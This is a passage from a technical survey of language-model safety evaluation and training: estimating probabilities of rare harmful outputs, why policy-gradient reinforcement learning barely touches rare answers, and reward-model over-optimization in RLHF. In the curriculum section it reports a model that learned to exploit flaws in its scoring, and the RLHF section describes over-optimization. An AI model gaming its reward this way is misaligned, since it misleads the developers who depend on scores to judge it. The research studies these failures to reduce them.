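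The tester has to know which prompts to draw. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) let a computer search for them. They gave random strings of tokens to three very small language models and treated a particular next token as the "failure". They used 4.3 billion random inputs to measure its true probability, which was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

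The first method raises the chance of individual input tokens that push the model towards the target. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that move the model closer to the target. This lets it find tokens that matter only in combination. On the largest of the three models, the second method had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.62 for giving every target the same best guess. Estimates that were always about a quarter of the true probability, or always about 11 times it, would also give a loss of 1.48.

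Even these results overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't have those answers in practice. They also found that both methods often returned zero for the rarest targets because the search had found no input that triggered them, and a developer could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

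Some triggers may be impossible to find by searching. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

### Sampling from an altered copy of the model

A model can also answer the same prompt safely thousands of times and then fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to bypass their safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

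To estimate small chances of an unsafe answer with fewer samples, researchers made an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The results matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

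The copy must have some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original might give. This is the overlap condition, which Angell and colleagues meet by blending the copy with the original model. They also need examples of harmful text to make the copy, and an automated judge to recognise harmful answers. An estimate for one prompt may not apply to another with the same meaning, since they found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

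Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use no examples of the failure. They retrain the copy towards a measurable signal associated with the failure, and pull the copy back towards the original whenever the weights become too uneven. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as 1 in a billion, using two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting where they could best check the answers, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

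The main danger is that the copy may learn only some of the ways to fail. Suppose an agent could delete a database with either of two commands and uses each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, but the copy learns to use only the first. A few thousand samples from the copy would contain many deletions by the first command and probably none by the second. The estimate would be half the true rate, and repeated runs would give similar estimates.

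### Approaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu avoid searching for inputs by working directly with activations. Their method, published in July 2026, breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce.
2. Draw many artificial activations from it, and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
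3. Discard the lowest-scoring ones and replace them with copies of the rest. Then vary the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a score below the current threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target is the top choice, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

If a tenth survive each time, nine rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in a billion.

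Parulekar and Liu compared this method with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same small models. One of Wu and Hilton's methods also avoids searching for inputs. It splits each activation into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into over 4 billion artificial ones. But it treats the two parts as independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

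Which method did best depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were weighted. When they counted about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept might reasonably prefer the method that errs on the high side.

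The new method depends on the distribution fitted in the first step. Parulekar and Liu assume that, after a transformation removes simple correlations, each number in an activation varies independently of the others, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes. The method may also reach activations that no real text could produce. The benchmark is unreliable for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion trials.

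### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be after testing only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

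−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

and uses those ten queries to estimate C and k.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a 1-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has moved a third closer to zero, from −6 to −4. The formula implies that it moves a third closer with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have about a 1.7% (10^(−1.78)) chance of producing a harmful answer.

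Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses the same instructions worded differently.

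The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also use their forecasts to estimate this total risk.

The forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries, which they may not if attackers adapt or people find new uses for the model. The test must also include enough queries to show how the model responds to the worst ones. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of including none of these, and a curve fitted to the other queries would not predict the failures they cause. A deployment with 90,000 queries would contain about nine of them. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities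 after release, so that developers can revise the forecast as real queries arrive.

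## What does a language model learn when only its sampled answers are scored?

Reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model samples, so it does little to remove a failure the model almost never produces or to encourage a good answer it almost never gives. Most of the evidence concerns good answers to maths problems, which a program can check thousands of times with little compute.

### Why training barely moves rare answers

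Suppose a model chooses from a fixed list of answers to a prompt. Each answer i has an adjustable number zᵢ, and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

Each answer also earns a reward Rᵢ, assumed here to be accurate, so the model's average reward is R̄ = Σ pⱼRⱼ. Raising zᵢ slightly adds probability to answer i at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and takes it from every other answer j at the rate pᵢpⱼ. The average reward therefore changes at the rate

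pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)Rᵢ − Σ pᵢpⱼRⱼ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

where the sum covers all the answers except i. Rᵢ − R̄ is the answer's advantage, which is how much better it is than the average. Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, moves each zᵢ in proportion to this rate. On average, the push on an answer is its probability times its advantage.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Average push |
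|---|---|---|---|
| Usual good answer | 89.98% | 1 | +0.09 |
| Common mistake | 10% | 0 | −0.09 |
| Harmful answer | 0.01% | 0 | −0.00009 |
| Unusual good answer | 0.01% | 1 | +0.00001 |

The push against the harmful answer is a thousand times weaker than the push against the common mistake. Even if the developers gave the harmful answer a reward of −10 instead of 0, the push against it would be about 80 times weaker. The rare harmful answer and the rare good answer both lose a little probability as the usual good answer gains some, because probabilities must add up to 100%. If training moves each zᵢ by a tenth of the push in the table, each rare answer loses about 0.7% of its probability.

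Real training uses a few sampled answers instead of these averages, so a rare answer usually gets no direct update and occasionally gets a strong one. With eight samples per prompt, the harmful answer would appear in about one group in 1,250. If a model avoided sampling a behaviour, developers would also be unable to score that behaviour.

A real model also uses the same billions of adjustable numbers to produce all its answers, rather than a separate number for each, so penalising common harmful answers can make similar rare ones less likely too. The formula is more accurate for a rare answer that has little in common with what the model usually writes.

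### Updates that miss a rare method

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method for tasks with checkable answers, samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without including a rare correct method. If μ is the model's chance of answering correctly and τ is its chance of doing so by the rare method, then for a group of N samples this probability is

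(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The term (1 − τ)^N is the chance that no sample uses the rare method. The formula then subtracts the chance that the group causes no update because its answers are either all correct by other methods or all wrong.

The table shows this for a model that solves a problem half the time and uses the rare method once in 100 attempts. The last two columns show how group size affected Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on six maths benchmarks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy and pass@256 measures whether the model can find a right answer in 256 tries.

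| Answers per group | Chance of an update that misses the rare method | Pass@1 after training | Pass@256 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 0.92 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 0.72 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| 256 | 0.08 | not tested | not tested |

With two samples per group, half the groups cause no update. With eight, almost every group causes one, but only 8% of groups include the rare method. With 256, 92% include it. The model's pass@256 tended to be lower at group sizes where a miss was more likely, although real problems vary too much for the formula to predict the worst group size. Before training, the model scored 10.9% on pass@1 and 70.5% on pass@256. GRPO with groups of eight more than tripled its pass@1 but lowered its pass@256.

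A correct method can lose probability when none of the sampled answers use it. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 79% of the time and by a rare one 1% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 20%. If a group of eight sampled answers contains six solutions by the common method and two wrong answers, training raises the logit for the common method and lowers the logit for wrong answers. If those two logits each move by 0.5 and the rare method's stays the same, the common method rises to 91%, wrong answers fall to 8%, and the rare method falls to 0.7%. After four such updates, the model is right more than 99% of the time but uses the rare method in fewer than one attempt in 500.

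Plyusov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers.

One proposed method makes smaller updates for prompts that the model already answers well. It multiplies the update from each prompt's group of sampled answers by (1 − success rate)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. A group with seven right answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one right answer gets 0.94. With groups of eight, the method raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6%. It also raised pass@256 for every combination of three training algorithms and three models, by 3.9 points on average.

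However, GRPO with a lower learning rate, which makes every update smaller, reached 69.2% on pass@256, so most of the improvement in the main test may come from changing the model less. The reweighted model's 70.3% is also about the same as its score before training, so the method prevented a drop in pass@256 but did not widen the range of problems the model could solve.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens existing ones

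Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly sharpens a model, meaning it makes the model more likely to give answers it could already give. They found that the base model, before this training, overtakes the trained one on pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) when k is large enough.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) drew up to 16,384 answers per question from base models and their trained versions, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model didn't, but lost 175 that its base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Losses exceeded gains in all eight main comparisons, though one model with 14 billion parameters lost only 23 questions and gained 16. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised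 an earlier ProRL model's single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but its base model also solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

Losses can grow as training continues. After 30 steps of a separate run tested on olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

Checking only final answers may overstate what base models can do, since a few of their thousands of varied attempts can reach the right number by luck. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on tasks that require a series of correct actions. It gave 14 pairs of base and finished models 128 attempts at each task. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the finished version of Gemma-4-31B succeeded on every attempt at 26% of tasks, while its base model had no such tasks. But the finished version failed every attempt at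 44% of tasks, compared with 12.4% for the base model. After about three attempts per task, the base model had completed more tasks at least once. Among the smallest Gemma models, the finished version still led after 128 attempts.

This comparison covers everything the developers did after the initial training, not just reinforcement learning. The base models also had help with the format of their actions, and the finished models ran without extended reasoning.

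*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) examines where gains in ordinary accuracy come from. Yang compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, drawing eight answers to each physics or maths problem. All but a few of the released models had trained with length limits that their starting models could already meet. Yang split each gain into three parts, shown here for physics problems at each model's training length limit.

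| Part of the gain | Average size, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Finishing before the length limit more often | 1.7 |
| Being right more often after finishing | 2.6 |
| Solving problems that the starting model got wrong in eight finished attempts, minus the reverse | 0.3 |

The last part never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and confirmed only five of these cases. The starting model solved most of the others when given more attempts. However, up to a third of the gain came from problems that the starting model never got right and sometimes failed to finish, and Yang does not count those as new knowledge. Similarly, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after training, and reports that its base model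 could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

In other experiments, training taught models to solve problems they could not solve before. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote puzzles in a new programming language, so no model could have seen the solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and plain GRPO made no progress because no sample earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded programs for each test they passed, and later returned to all-or-nothing rewards. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

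Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model from scratch on known rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they could check every step it took. The hardest problems needed too many steps to fit within the model's length limit. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but after reinforcement learning it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by rewriting "bae" directly as "a" instead of first rewriting it as "bc" and then "bc" as "a".

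A version of the model trained only on its own successful answers improved faster at first, then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules. This training teaches the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including the wrong ones. GRPO also uses the failed answers, so it discourages steps that are more common in them than in successful ones.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more modest expansion. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could answer 77 before training and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On maths problems without a search tool, it gained three and lost three.

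Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so an answer "beyond" the base model is one too rare to appear in a given number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that combining existing skills reliably is a new ability. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. Getting each step right 90% of the time raises this to 35%, although the model has learned no new step. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning produces new combinations only if the model already has the component skills.

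In the two clearest cases of expansion, the models could earn rewards before they could solve the hard problems, either by getting partial credit or by practising on easier problems. Sharpening is much more common among the released models. But the models in these comparisons had at most 35 billion parameters, so the results don't show how much the far larger training runs at leading companies add.

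### How training for one goal affects the next

Developers often train a model for several goals in turn. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* that training for one goal can make successes on the next too rare to reinforce. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either on maths or on following exact instructions about, for example, length and format. They then tested each model on the other goal and trained it further on that goal.

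After maths training, Qwen3-8B-Base's average success rate on one instruction-following test rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. An overseer who saw only the average would think that maths training had prepared the model well for the next stage, even though fewer prompts now had any successful answers to reinforce.

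When instruction training came first, it made the model more likely to state an answer immediately instead of working step by step. When maths training began, 33.6% of maths problems still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, which GRPO needs in order to learn. After 20 steps, only 1.6% did. The model's accuracy had improved, but it now always solved 47.7% of the problems and never solved 50.8%, so further training had almost no problems left to learn from.

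Training changed the model's probabilities most at the first token of an answer. The researchers could change its chance of finding a correct solution by controlling how answers began, so the model had not simply forgotten how to do maths.

Wei and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its maths-trained version while it learned to follow instructions. Only the strongest penalty preserved most of the model's maths accuracy, and it also produced the smallest gains in following instructions. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

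### Ways to keep rare answers in training

Sampling larger groups of answers is the simplest remedy. *BroRL* (2025) shows analytically that larger groups reduce the harm to correct answers outside the sample, and in its simulations, no correct answer lost probability when the groups were large enough. But it takes about 0.69/τ samples to have an even chance of drawing an answer with probability τ at least once. That is 69 samples for an answer that appears once in 100 attempts and about 6,900 for the harmful answer in the first example.

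Plyusov and colleagues also compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, using groups of eight and the same maths benchmarks:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| Extra reward for unlikely correct answers | 37.1% | 69.1% |
| Bonus for spreading probability more evenly (entropy bonus) | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| Smaller updates on prompts with high success | 38.6% | 70.3% |
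| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | 37.2% | 72.0% |
| Differential smoothing, another method for countering sharpening | 37.7% | 73.8% |

Only the last two did better on pass@256 than the model before training.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, reward answers that differ from the rest of their group. An answer's total reward is

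R + β × hᵀΣ⁻¹h

where R is the reward for correctness, h summarises the model's internal activations for that answer, Σ summarises those for the whole group, and β sets the size of the bonus. Jiang and colleagues' lending method uses the square root of a similar quantity to favour unfamiliar applicants. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained with this bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the same model trained with plain GRPO did in 256. Rewarding unlikely correct answers worked slightly better for fewer than 64 attempts and worse for more.

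This bonus still can't apply to an answer the model never samples, and it depends on the model's activations reflecting useful differences between answers. Tuyls and colleagues also used the same measure to choose among answers a model had already written, which helped most strong models but sometimes hurt weak ones. Sampling at a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and the measure didn't help in that setting, probably because incoherent text can look novel.

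Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, protect unlikely tokens instead of whole answers. They found that GRPO gradually eliminates unlikely uses of words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. In their experiments, an entropy bonus made training collapse sooner because it also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost".

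The method treats tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability as noise. If the top token has a probability of 60%, the threshold is 1.2%. When a token is above the threshold but among the least likely in the training batch, and appears in an answer that scored below average, the method adds a penalty for pushing its probability towards zero. Qwen3-14B-Base reached an average accuracy of 60.17% on five maths benchmarks with this method, 2.66 points above the best alternative. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model kept more of its rare solutions. The method would also partly protect a rare harmful token, because it considers a token's probability, not its meaning.

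Oh and colleagues adjust the temperature to the difficulty of each prompt, sampling more varied answers to hard prompts and more predictable answers to easy ones. In two environments for training agents, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and the share of tasks the model could solve in repeated attempts.

If a model never succeeds on a problem, developers can supply part of the solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes sampling many answers to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, adding a few worked solutions from a teacher, and training on problems of suitable difficulty. Developers repeat these steps as the model improves.

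In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang tried five ways of supplying the physical set-up of difficult problems, including hints and a teacher's full solutions. None of the four that Yang could evaluate clearly beat plain reinforcement learning on new problems. The fifth rewarded the model for describing the set-up correctly, but the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Training lasted at most 60 updates, so longer training might work better.

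## When does a reward model need new human judgements?

A reward model, unlike a program that checks maths answers, may work less well on answers from some models than from others. People usually judge answers from an early version of a language model, but the reward model then scores answers from later versions, which may have lengths, formats or tricks that were rare among the answers people judged. A lender would have the same problem if it fitted a risk formula to salaried borrowers and then used it to choose among self-employed applicants.

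### Why more judgements of early answers may not help

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue that a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly can be wrong about later answers, even with unlimited human judgements of early ones.

Suppose people like longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a very simple reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each word. Early in training, the AI system nearly always writes between 100 and 200 words, so the best fit adds points for every word. Training then lengthens the answers until most have between 200 and 300 words. People now prefer the shorter of almost any two answers, so the reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly. More judgements of early answers wouldn't fix this, however many were collected,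 because very few of those answers are longer than 200 words. Fitting the reward model to judgements of the later answers would make it subtract points for each word instead.

To state this generally, let θ₁ be the reward model's settings that best predict people's choices between early answers, and θ₂ the settings that best predict their choices between later answers. Unlimited early data lead to θ₁, and by definition

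prediction error on later answers with θ₁ ≥ prediction error on later answers with θ₂

If the reward model can represent people's preferences exactly, the same settings are best everywhere, so the two errors are equal and the shift matters only while data are limited.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of people, trained other reward models on its judgements, and trained policies to score well on those models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the trained reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell, which is called over-optimization.

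The experiments measured how far a policy had moved from the starting model by its KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over the answers the new policy writes. At a KL divergence of 10, a typical answer from the new policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as it was at the start. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is based on this divergence, but in these experiments the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance.

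Most of the experiments below also use a gold model, so judgements are free and the true score is known. But people are less consistent than a program, and their preferences may be harder to imitate.

### Reweighting the old judgements

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old judgements and give more weight to answers that the current policy would write. For a prompt x and two judged answers a and b, with π as the early policy and π′ as the current one, the weight is

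[π′(a | x) × π′(b | x)] / [π(a | x) × π(b | x)]

These are the importance weights from the help desk's log, applied to pairs of answers. If the current policy is ten times as likely to write one answer as the policy that wrote the answers, and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts 30 times. The person's choice doesn't appear in the formula because people's preference between two answers doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

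In the experiments, the researchers trained a policy, then once or twice retrained the reward model with these weights and continued training the policy. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

| Task and language model | Standard training | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
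| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge instead of the gold model, two corrections raised the win rate for summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of the improvement came from another change. After each correction, the researchers penalised the policy for moving away from its latest version instead of its starting point. In a separate run on summaries, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and two corrections raised it further to 71.7%. Weakening the original penalty did not work as well.

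To keep the formula's weights stable, the researchers also raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The judgements therefore counted almost equally unless the original weights were extremely large or small. The results are good evidence that the whole procedure works, but weak evidence that exact reweighting would work.

Exact weights become extremely large as the current policy moves away from the early one. At a KL divergence of 25, a typical answer from the current policy is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as likely under that policy as under the early one, and for a pair of answers the two ratios multiply. The old data would contain practically no such answers, so the fit would depend on the few old pairs that most resembled them. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root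 of the number of judgements. If the largest weight grows tenfold, keeping the same bound takes a hundred times as many judgements.

### Collecting new judgements each round

The alternative is to have people judge the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a gold model instead of people to supply the judgements.

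After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at large KL divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Training the reward model on the judgements from every round worked best. This gave it both more data and newer data, and the newer data helped on its own. A reward model trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse, even though it had no more judgements than the first one. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little when the models were small, but with larger models it came close to matching a single model trained on all the data.

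Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round kept that round's faults, over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward model had new data. Policies moved part of the way back to the original model improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

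This seems to conflict with Ackermann and colleagues' success in continuing from the latest policy. One possible explanation is that Wolf and colleagues used a very weak penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, so their policies may have gone much further wrong before each new round. A developer who stops each round early has less need to restart.

Some methods try to avoid asking people again. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the policy's own answers without new human labels, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. These methods may make better use of existing judgements, but they cannot detect that people dislike a new kind of answer if nothing in the old judgements implies it. A lender that labels refused applicants with its own predictions has the same limitation.

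### Choosing which answers people judge

Developers usually draw both answers in a pair from the current policy. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, do this for only half the pairs. For each of the others, they draw one answer from a version of the model that exaggerates what training has changed so far, and one from a version that partly undoes it. If h and h₀ are the logits that the current and starting models give a token, the two versions use

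(1 + β)h − βh₀ and (1 − β)h + βh₀

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1, as in their experiments, and training has raised the odds of one word over another from 1:1 to 4:1. The two versions then use odds of about 4.6:1 and 3.5:1.

According to the analysis behind this rule, pairs of answers are more useful to ask people about when they are close in quality but different in content. A judgement reveals little if people would choose one answer 99% of the time, and it gives the model little to change if the two answers are nearly identical.

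Feng and colleagues tested PILAF with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model until its own probabilities predict people's choices. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and a simulated judge. When judgements arrived in large batches, PILAF matched the other methods' final scores with about 40% less training and correspondingly fewer judgements. It also stayed closer to the starting model, ending at a KL divergence of 25, compared with 35 for ordinary sampling. When judgements arrived after every training step, PILAF and ordinary sampling reached almost the same score, but PILAF again stayed closer to the starting model. PILAF needs about 50% more computation to write each pair, which usually costs little compared with paying experts to judge it.

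### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how well the judged answers represent those that a policy would produce. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define a coverage coefficient for it. If π is the policy that wrote the judged answers and π* is the best policy, the coefficient for a single prompt is

Σ π*(a) × [π*(a) / π(a)]

The sum runs over all possible answers. The coefficient is 1 when the two policies are identical and grows as the judged answers become less representative.

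Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the best policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. If the judged answers came from a model that gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, the coefficient is

0.2 × (0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 × (0.8 / 0.1) = 6.4

After reweighting, 1,000 judged answers would then be about as informative as 1,000 / 6.4, or 155, drawn from the best policy.

| Chance of B when people judged the answers | Coverage coefficient | What 1,000 judged answers are worth |
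|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 735 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 155 |
| 1% | 64 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 640 | 2 |

If one round of training raises the chance of B from 10% to 50%, the next 1,000 judgements are worth almost five times as much as the first 1,000.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the damage from reward shift using a coverage coefficient and the reward model's error on its training data. More judgements of the same kind of answers can reduce only the training error, but judgements of answers closer to the current policy's can improve coverage.

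### Whether the policy's own randomness is enough

People seldom judge B if the current policy seldom writes it. Theorists disagree about whether developers need optimism, a deliberate bonus for answers that might be good, as in the lending rule that favoured unfamiliar applicants. The alternative is greedy sampling, in which developers fit the reward model to the current data, train the policy on that model and sample new answers from the policy. Despite the name, the policy still samples at random rather than always giving the top answer.

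Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that comparisons become uninformative when rewards differ widely. Suppose people's choices follow the usual formula linking rewards to preferences. An answer from the starting model has a reward of 0, and two new answers have rewards of 8 and 9. In 10,000 comparisons with the old answer, the first new answer would lose about three times and the second about once. Telling which new answer is better this way would take a huge number of comparisons, and each extra point of reward for both would multiply that number by about 2.7. If the new answers were compared directly with each other, the better one would win 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons would probably be enough.

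The amount of data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the reward range, R, which is the gap between the best and worst possible answers. Earlier guarantees had this exponential growth even for methods that used optimism. Chen and colleagues make two changes:

- **A bonus for winning.** Among explanations that fit the judgements about equally well, their method favours those under which the policy would most often beat a comparison policy. Earlier methods gave the bonus for high reward.
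- **A better opponent.** Training runs in stages, and the policy produced by each stage becomes the comparison policy for the next. This keeps the comparisons close enough to be informative.

They prove that the data needed then grow no faster than R⁷. Doubling the range R multiplies this bound by 128, whereas it would square an exponential bound. The gain in practice was modest. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, their method had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for DPO without a bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark that adjusts for the length of answers, their method scored 40.1 and DPO scored 36.1.

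Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that greedy sampling is enough when the goal includes staying close to the starting model. They maximise

average reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the starting model

so a small η means a strong penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can make an answer at most e^η times as likely as the starting model does, and at least e^(−η) times. With η = 1, an answer that starts at 10% must end between 3.7% and 27%. The starting model therefore already produces everything the best policy would, at a similar rate, and the learner doesn't need to search for it. Wu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best penalised policy grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

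Both theorems hold, because they make different assumptions:

- **The goal.** Chen and colleagues compare the policy with the best possible answer and make the penalty vanishingly small. Wu and colleagues compare it with the best penalised policy, which deliberately keeps giving some worse answers.
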